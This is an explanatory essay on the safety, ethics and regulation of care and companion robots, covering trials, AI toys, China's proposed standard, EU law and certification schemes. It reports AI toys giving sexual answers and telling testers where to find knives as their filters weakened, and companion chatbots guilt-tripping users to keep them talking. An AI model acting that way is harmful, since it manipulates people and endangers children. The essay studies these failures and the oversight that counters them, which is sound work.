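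*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a Japanese trial with 73 lonely people aged 65 or over who lived alone. Half of them had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points was statistically significant, but smaller than the 7 points the researchers had considered meaningful when they planned the trial.

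Trained operators read each message, day and night, and wrote the replies that the robot spoke. Family members could also send messages through it. The control group got no extra attention, so the trial can't separate the effect of a robot from the effect of somebody answering. The trial is relevant to the Sharkeys' worry because participants reported how often they met or phoned friends and relatives, and this did not change significantly compared with the control group. But four weeks is probably too short for relatives to get out of the habit of calling.

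Reviews of newer robots that use language models report similarly mixed results. In one study covered by *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, people in London and Osaka liked the idea of a companion robot but worried about privacy and losing human contact.

### Toys that talk

AI toys are companion robots for children, often plush animals with a chatbot inside. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven of them for its 2026 report. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), a panda and a rabbit gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave "a detailed 10-point list" of places to look for knives. The toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

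Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that Common Sense Media, another advocacy group, judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable in January. Testers probably ask more provocative questions than most children do, so the rate in ordinary play is probably lower. But children are also easier to influence than adults. In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues asked seven- to nine-year-olds to compare the lengths of lines. The children scored 87 percent alone and 75 percent when a group of small robots gave wrong answers, whereas the robots did not sway adults.

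Short tests can easily miss such failures. Suppose a toy gives one dangerous answer in every 1,000 replies. A tester who asks 100 questions has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.999¹⁰⁰), but a child who hears 50 replies a day will get a dangerous one about every 20 days. A toy that picks from a fixed set of recorded replies avoids this problem, because a tester can listen to all of them. It may also be the better toy. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) argues that a good toy is "90% kid and 10% toy", and a chatbot that invents the story leaves less for the child to do.

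Some toys can also listen to children. In 2017 Germany's telecommunications regulator banned My Friend Cayla, an internet-connected doll, as a concealed surveillance device and told parents to destroy it. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026) reports that some advocates want US states to ban AI toys altogether.

### China's planned ethics standard

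On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The notice seeks comment on a plan to write the standard, not on a finished text, and the public has from 3 to 9 December to respond. Definitions, thresholds and test methods are therefore still to come. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, and Stan (2026), in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, describe what it would require:

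- The robot continuously indicates that it is a robot while it is switched on.
- It limits excessive emotional companionship and does not lead users into emotional dependence.
- The user actively confirms any intimate physical contact beforehand.
- One touch switches off the emotional mode.
- The maker obtains informed consent for data, protects private settings automatically and encrypts biometric data. The robot deletes stored data within set times, and scrapping it destroys the rest for good.
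- Each robot carries a unique, tamper-proof identifier, so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible.

The standard would cover humanoids that work closely with people, including in elder care and child care. China's science ministry had issued broader guidelines on robot research and development on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the ministry asked developers of robots for children, older people and disabled people to prevent over-reliance and emotional manipulation.

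Demand for such robots already exists. In the summer, the Chinese company UBTech launched lifelike humanoids for "emotional companionship" and insisted they were "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports more than 13,000 pre-orders, over ten times the company's sales of full-size humanoids in 2025. Stan reports that UBTech is also helping to draft the ethics standard. UBTech's engineers know what is feasible, but the company has a commercial interest in how the standard defines "excessive".

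### Which requirements a test can check

| Requirement | What a test can check | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identify as a robot | Whether the notice stays on throughout use | Whether a toddler or a person with dementia understands it |
| Confirm intimate contact | Whether the arm waits for a "yes" | Whether the person felt free to refuse |
| Switch off the emotional mode | Whether preset gestures, expressions and phrases stop | Affection in sentences that a language model composes |
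| Delete data | Whether anyone can recover data from the robot | Copies elsewhere, or a model trained on the data |
| Tamper-proof identifier | Whether anyone can alter or copy it | Which person was responsible |
| Do not encourage dependence | Whether the robot uses tactics on a list | Other tactics, and dependence that arises without any |

Even a simple requirement that robots identify themselves as robots could mislead users. If BOCCO emo had truthfully announced that it was a robot, a listener might have concluded that no person would hear her answer. A light should show when a human operator is listening or speaking, as with a remotely controlled home robot.

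The emotional switch is easy to build if a separate program controls the robot's smile and tone of voice. In a robot that uses a foundation model, warmth also comes from the choice of words, and the switch might only add an instruction to the prompt, which the model could fail to follow, as it could with a robot constitution. The standard will have to define the emotional mode as a list of outputs before anybody can test whether the mode is off.

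"Do not encourage dependence" is the hardest to check, partly because it combines what the robot does with what happens to the user. Designers can test the robot's behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells across popular companion apps and found that in more than a third the chatbot tried to keep the user talking, for example by making her feel guilty. A SLEEC rule could forbid this: when the user says goodbye, then end the conversation within ten seconds, unless she has mentioned an emergency, in which case offer to call for help. A tester can run thousands of simulated goodbyes and count the violations.

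Only a long trial can show whether the user becomes dependent, by measuring how much she sees other people and how she copes once the robot is gone. Counting conversations is a poor substitute. In the Japanese trial, participants exchanged between 1 and 18 messages a day with the robot. A limit of ten would have affected only the most talkative, and the count doesn't show whether the robot helped these people the most or was isolating them.

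How a product ends also matters when users depend on it. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and the robots would stop working, which left parents to explain the loss to their children. A regulator could require companion robots to keep their basic functions without the maker's servers, and a tester can check this by unplugging the router.

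### Consent from people who cannot fully give it

Many residents in the PARO trial had severe dementia and could not have understood a consent form. Moyle and colleagues obtained written consent from these residents' next of kin, and also asked the residents for verbal assent at every session. A care robot could follow the same pattern. An authorised person would set the limits on what the robot may do, the robot would ask each time, and a refusal would always stop it. For a young child, a parent would consent and the child would assent.

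*Considerations for designing socially assistive robots for older adults* notes that a robot interrupts the user less if it goes ahead unless they object than if it waits for their approval. But the robot then treats silence as permission, which is unsafe with someone who is slow to speak. The robot should wait for agreement before hugging someone or helping them wash. It also has to recognise nonverbal refusals, such as turning away or stiffening.

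A relative's consent has limits. A son may agree to a camera in his mother's bedroom because it reassures him. Staff should ask what she would have wanted, and choose a less intrusive sensor if one is enough. A pressure mat by the bed can detect that she has got up without recording her.

### When protection becomes paternalism

Suppose an 82-year-old woman of sound mind lives alone and talks to a companion robot every evening. She knows it is a machine. She has given it a name, and she would rather talk to it than go to the lunch club her daughter recommends. A robot programmed to limit companionship might tell her that she has talked enough for today.

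Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes only to make sure that a choice is informed and voluntary, from hard paternalism, which overrides an informed and voluntary choice for the person's own good. John Stuart Mill thought it right to stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him, but thought that a man who knew the danger should be free to cross. Most of the Chinese proposals are soft paternalism. Rules that a robot must identify itself as a robot, have an off switch and not manipulate people all help the woman choose for herself. A limit that she couldn't lift would be hard paternalism. It would treat her like a child, which was one of the Sharkeys' fears about robots.

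There are still reasons to limit her conversations with the robot. Attachment grows gradually, so she may never have decided to spend every evening this way. That supports asking her every few months whether she is happy with the arrangement. The company also earns more if she spends her evenings with the robot, which supports strict rules on manipulation. Her family may visit less because she seems content, but rationing her conversations would not bring them back. A default limit that she can change in one step seems defensible for a competent adult, but a fixed limit does not, at least until longer trials show serious harm.

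Children can't yet judge how an attachment could harm them, so firm limits are easier to justify for a four-year-old and should loosen by the teenage years. Old age alone doesn't justify such limits, because most older people are competent and a limit based on age would restrict many who need no protection. The science ministry's guidelines nevertheless group older people with children. As with restraint, people rather than the robot should judge who is competent, and someone may be competent to make one decision but not another.

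The woman can also decide now what should happen if she develops dementia. She might want to keep the robot, let her daughter see its fall alerts but not its conversations, and have a label on its chest identify it as a robot instead of spoken reminders. Staff would still need to watch how she reacts, because a robot she enjoys today might frighten her later.

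## What certification and law require, and what a certificate shows

A company must complete a conformity assessment before it can sell a home-care robot in the European Union. In this assessment, the maker or an independent body shows that the product meets legal requirements. The maker usually does most of the work itself.

### From a list of hazards to the CE mark

Suppose the robot has wheels and one arm. It fetches things, brings tablets in a locked drawer and calls for help if its owner falls. Its engineers would go through these steps:

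1. They write down what the robot is for, who will use it and how people might foreseeably misuse it, for example by leaning on it to stand up.
2. They list the hazards and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be.
3. They reduce the risks, starting with the design, then adding guards and sensors, then warnings.
4. Where safety depends on electronics, they define a safety function, such as limiting the arm's speed, and work out how reliable it has to be.
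5. They test the robot and keep the results in its technical documentation.
6. They complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the robot meets EU law and attach the CE mark.

Part of the hazard list might look like this:

| Hazard | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The arm hits her face | Light, padded arm and a monitored speed limit | Run the arm into a force gauge |
| The robot topples when she leans on it | Wide, heavy base | Push and pull it while it carries a full load |
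| It drives off the top stair | Downward sensors that stop the wheels | Approach stairs at full speed on carpet and tile, in sunlight and in the dark |
| The drawer opens for the wrong packet | Barcode lock | Try wrong, damaged and outdated packets |

ISO 13849-1, a standard for control systems, grades the reliability of safety functions from a to e. The engineers find the grade that the arm's speed limit needs by asking whether an injury could be permanent, whether the person is often exposed to the hazard, and whether she could avoid it. A blow to the face could do permanent harm, and the owner is near the robot every day. If she could step back in time, the speed limit needs grade d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If she is too frail to step back, it needs grade e, which allows less than one per ten million hours.

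A dangerous failure here means the speed limit has stopped working, whether or not anybody gets hurt. If 10,000 robots ran all year, grade d would allow up to about 88 such failures and grade e up to about 9.

For most machines, the maker can do the assessment alone. The CE mark is then the maker's own claim and doesn't show that anyone else has examined the robot. For some riskier categories, the law requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government for the task. A buyer who reads that a robot is "certified" should ask who issued the certificate, which requirements it covers, and which model and software version the issuer tested.

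### Voluntary standards, harmonised standards and laws

Standards are usually voluntary, but makers can use harmonised standards to show that a robot meets EU law. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write these standards and cites the finished ones in the EU's Official Journal. Following a cited standard gives a maker a presumption of conformity: authorities must assume the robot meets the legal requirements that the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A maker may choose another method, but then has to show that the result meets the law.

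The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so following a harmonised standard on batteries creates no presumption about the arm. Where no harmonised standard exists, the maker must still assess the risks using current technical standards. To avoid liability, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to also consider the state of science and technology.

The United States has no general procedure for approving home robots before they are sold. A maker can have a robot tested against UL 3300, a voluntary standard for service and companion robots, and a retailer may require this testing.

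### ISO 13482 and its revision

The main international safety standard for care robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. According to its summary, no exhaustive, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published. The EU cited this edition under its old machinery law, so following it has given makers a presumption of conformity with that law.

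The standard excludes toys, medical devices and industrial robots (ISO 10218 covers industrial robots). The medical exclusion could affect the robot with the tablet drawer, depending on what its maker sells it to do. A robot sold to carry packets that a pharmacist has prepared may count as an ordinary service robot, but one sold to decide when a dose is due may count as a medical device, which has to meet different and often stricter rules.

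ISO has been revising the standard for years. The final draft of the new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was registered for approval on 24 July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia, which tracks ISO projects. In June 2026 it was still in the approval phase, and the 2014 edition remained current.

The earlier draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds clauses on cybersecurity, data privacy and the use of lifts. It also covers mental stress, physical contact and autonomous decisions. One annex sets binding requirements for the reliability of safety functions. Two other annexes link the standard to the old and new EU machinery laws, but the new edition will give a presumption of conformity only after the European Commission cites it.

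### Whether a standard can define safe behaviour

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks that the revision leaves out the hardest part. The argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. A home robot changes what people do, and their behaviour changes what the robot senses and does next.
2. Safety therefore depends on the person and the robot together, so nobody can establish it by testing the robot alone.
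3. The revision acknowledges hazards such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong autonomous decisions, but sets no binding criteria, test methods or means of enforcement for hazards that arise from the interaction.
4. Makers will build in their own assumptions about how people behave, and these will be hard to change once the robots are in use.

Suppose the care robot always stops when its owner steps in front of it. After a few weeks, she no longer looks before crossing its path. The robot performs as it did in the maker's tests, but a missed detection is now more likely to injure her than when it arrived.

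One reply is that a general standard cannot do what Lee wants. The revision covers both robots that people wear and robots that fetch and carry, and according to its 2024 draft, risks vary with a robot's type, its purpose and the way people install, program and use it. A minimum distance from people would be pointless for a robot that helps someone stand up, and might be too short for one carrying hot soup. Enforcement is also a job for governments, since ISO cannot fine anyone or take a robot off the market.

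This explains why ISO can't set one limit for every robot, but the same test can be used for robots with different limits. Safety testers crash different cars into the same barrier. A standard could similarly require every maker of home robots to test them in the same set of encounters, with people who use walking frames, people who don't respond to speech, and people who have lived with the robot for a month. ISO 13482 is a type-C standard, which covers a particular kind of machine and takes precedence over more general ones. If it is still too general for such tests, somebody needs to write narrower standards under it.

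The 2024 draft has a subclause on verifying and validating the measures against autonomous decisions, so Lee's criticism goes slightly too far if it suggests that makers don't have to test these decisions at all. But an instruction to verify leaves each maker to devise its own test, so a buyer can't compare the results.

Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the standard treats as normal. Older adults are often the main intended users of care robots, but Lee says they are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. According to a footnote in the 2024 draft, makers should consider whether figures in certain other standards, such as how fast people approach a machine, suit older people and children, but makers are left to find better figures themselves. Research may not supply them soon. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid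 Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards or on social and ethical questions.

### Standards for ethical hazards and transparency

The British standards body BSI published BS 8611 in 2016 and revised it in 2023. The standard applies the method of safety risk assessment to ethics. It defines an ethical hazard as a possible source of ethical harm, which includes harm to psychological well-being and to society. The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards, among them deception, loss of privacy, addiction and loss of jobs. For each hazard, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and to check whether these measures work.

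The maker of the companion robot that an older woman talks to every evening might list emotional dependence as a hazard, ban tactics that prolong conversations, and run a long trial to check whether users see fewer people. This puts dependence in the same document as physical hazards such as batteries and stairs, where an engineer has to deal with it. But BS 8611 is a guide that makes recommendations, so a robot cannot pass or fail it. Rating each hazard by likelihood and severity also works badly for some ethical problems. If a robot tells a daughter something her mother wanted kept secret, its rarity doesn't make it acceptable to the mother.

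IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that the engineers' association IEEE approved in 2021, can be tested more directly. It defines levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 1, a user gets clear written information about how the robot behaves. At level 3, the user can ask why the robot has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. The standard does not set the level a given robot needs, so the maker, a customer or a regulator has to choose.

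A tester can easily check whether a robot answers when its owner asks why it called the nurse. Checking whether the answer is true is harder, especially if a language model writes it, because the tester has to compare it with a log that the model cannot edit.

Neither standard gives a presumption of conformity with EU law. China's proposed ethics standard for humanoids would go further than both by making some ethical requirements mandatory.

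### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes some household appliances, which other laws cover. But a care robot probably counts as machinery, because the EU has treated ISO 13482 as a machinery standard.

The regulation contains new rules for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour, meaning that their behaviour or logic can develop through machine learning:

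- The maker fixes the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither learning nor an operator may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and the space in which it may move.
- It must be able to record data about the decisions of its software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five.
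- People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The rule about a defined task suits a robot that delivers meals. A maker of a general-purpose robot could define the task as "household help", which would rule out very little.

The regulation also addresses some matters that force limits do not cover. Makers must consider the psychological stress of interacting with a machine and, where relevant, have the machine communicate what it is about to do and why.

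Autonomous mobile machines must, where relevant, have a supervisory function that lets a remote supervisor receive information about the machine, including warnings of danger, and stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's working area, directly or through cameras, and the machine must not run while the function is off. These rules suit a tractor in a field better than a robot in a bedroom, where a stranger could be watching live video of someone getting dressed. The words "where relevant" allow a different arrangement at home, but the maker would have to justify it.

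A notified body must assess any self-evolving system that uses machine learning to perform a safety function, even if the maker has followed every standard. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, or it could also include a neural network that the maker trained and then froze.

A maker can avoid this question by keeping learned software out of the safety functions. A foundation model then plans the robot's errands while a conventional controller limits speed and force. This is sound engineering, but it means no outside expert has to examine the model, even though it can cause harm that those limits do not prevent. Only the maker's own risk assessment has to cover that harm.

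### How the 2026 amendment changed the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override its decisions and stop it safely. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

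Under the original AI Act, makers of some robots would have had to satisfy both that act and the Machinery Regulation. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, complained that the overlap created "confusing and tangled requirements". In July 2026 the European Union amended both laws, moving machinery to a list of products not directly subject to most of the AI Act's duties. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, reports in its notice *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came with little warning and remained contentious for a long time.

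The amendment also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The oversight duty for a care robot now depends on what its AI does:

| AI in the robot | Where the oversight duty comes from | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A self-evolving system that stops the arm near people | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added the duty | By 2 August 2028 |
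| A safety system in a robot that is a medical device and needs outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that infers emotions from a face or voice | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| A model that plans errands and chooses what to fetch | Possibly neither | None |

The planning model is the most worrying case because it can cause harm but may escape the oversight duty. The amendment counts an AI system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, which seems to include a model that could fetch the wrong medicine. But a safety component is high-risk only if product law also requires an outside assessment. For a robot of this kind, the Machinery Regulation requires one only where self-evolving software performs a safety function. A planning model that performs no such function may therefore fall outside the high-risk category.

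Critics object to the change for machinery as a whole. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker and does not brake, with no record to show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They argue that the amendment leaves safeguards unsettled until 2028, and that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, also opposes the change in *AI Omnibus deal*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the amendment, however, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

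The delay comes mainly from the postponement of the AI Act's duties for AI in products, which would now start in August 2028 even if machinery had stayed under them. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on records and supervision start in January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, reasonably concludes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

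The amendment lists the parts of the AI Act that the Commission must carry over, including human oversight, record-keeping, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, but not the duty of organisations that use the system to assign competent overseers. A care agency could therefore receive a robot with a well-designed stop function and have no duty under either law to train anyone to use it, although employment or care law may require this.

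### When the software changes

A certificate describes the robot as it was when tested. If the maker replaces the robot's foundation model six months later, the robot may look the same and carry the same CE mark but make different decisions. Perlo and colleagues argue that current rules are ill-suited to robots that keep learning, and they call for mandatory testing and certification.

EU law regulates changes to a robot partly by whether the maker planned them. Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if the maker did not plan it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain kinds of new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's duties and must assess the robot again. Before sale, the maker must also consider hazards that could arise as the robot's behaviour evolves as intended. This works if the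 maker can describe that evolution in advance, such as learning the layout of a house, but less well if a new foundation model slightly changes thousands of decisions.

The AI Act's transition rule may discourage improvements. A maker that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A maker of emotion-recognition software could therefore sell an old version for years, while a competitor with a safer new one would have to comply in full.

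Retesting every update helps, but a test of reasonable size can miss a serious fault, as it can with talking toys. A robot that fails in 3 scenes out of 1,000 would get through 1,000 test scenes without failing about 5 percent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰), and would make 15 mistakes a day if it took 5,000 actions. A maker can limit the damage by keeping the safety controller unchanged when it updates the model, installing the update in a few supervised homes first, and keeping the old version ready to restore.

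The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. A maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply an update that safety requires, even if the product has a CE mark.

Even if its software never changes, a robot that passed its tests in twenty apartments may fail in a house with glass doors, a large dog and a resident who moves the furniture every week.

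### Authorising one robot for one place

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose that permission should depend on the place as well as the robot. ARC stands for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, and its authors work with Wybe Labs, a company that develops certification schemes for robots. They published it in September 2026 as a proposal for testing and comment, with no legal status. It has three layers:

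1. Testers check whether the robot's AI model respects physical safety limits, using Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark.
2. An independent body tests the whole robot on eight abilities, including whether it recognises that it should not act.
3. The operator of the site and a named responsible person authorise one robot to do one kind of task at one site.

The same robot could work alone in a warehouse but need supervision in a care home. Physically assisting a person would always require live supervision. Evidence from a care home would not count towards permission to work in a private household. The scheme also limits the autonomy of robots that learn on site, because they may no longer behave as they did when assessed.

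In the main example, a robot delivers meals in a care home. It averages 857 on the eight abilities, apparently out of 1,000, but scores 720 for dealing with unfamiliar situations, below an illustrative minimum of 750. The robot therefore starts under supervision despite its good average. To work more independently, it must complete at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. When something goes wrong, it must follow a routine at least 98 percent of the time: secure what it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe place, notify the responsible person and wait. A near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the permission.

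This deals with the changing robot and the changing site better than a single certificate does. But Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody has validated the thresholds, and 400 hours is too short a test. The limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows only one in the whole period. If interventions occur at random, a robot whose true rate is twice the limit would still pass about 41 percent of the time, and one at four times the limit would pass about 9 percent of the time. A robot exactly at the limit would fail about 26 percent of the time. Even with no interventions, the period would have to last about 1,200 hours to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was below the limit.

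The number of interventions also depends on the supervisor. Someone who has stopped paying attention intervenes less often, which makes the robot look safer. The care home could include a few deliberate errors and extend the trial if the supervisor misses them.

The rule on injuries may have a similar effect. Any harm to a vulnerable person revokes the permission and must be reported. Most residents of a care home are vulnerable, so a small scratch could end the robot's work there. The rule is cautious, but it gives a manager who relies on the robot a reason not to record the scratch. The manager also helps decide whether to authorise the robot, so somebody with no stake in the result should be able to inspect the records. Wybe Labs proposes to use a blockchain to protect certificates from tampering, but Eide and Holt admit that this cannot show whether the test was sound.

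Private homes are the hardest sites for such a scheme. A household robot that also needed 400 supervised hours and worked two hours a day would need a supervisor for 200 days. Few families could do this, and a remote supervisor would see much of their private life. A maker could instead gather most of the evidence in volunteers' homes, then have a technician spend a day or two in each new owner's home, checking the stairs, the doors, the lighting and how the owner responds to the robot. The technician would authorise only the tasks that went well, and return after a major update or when the owner's health changed.
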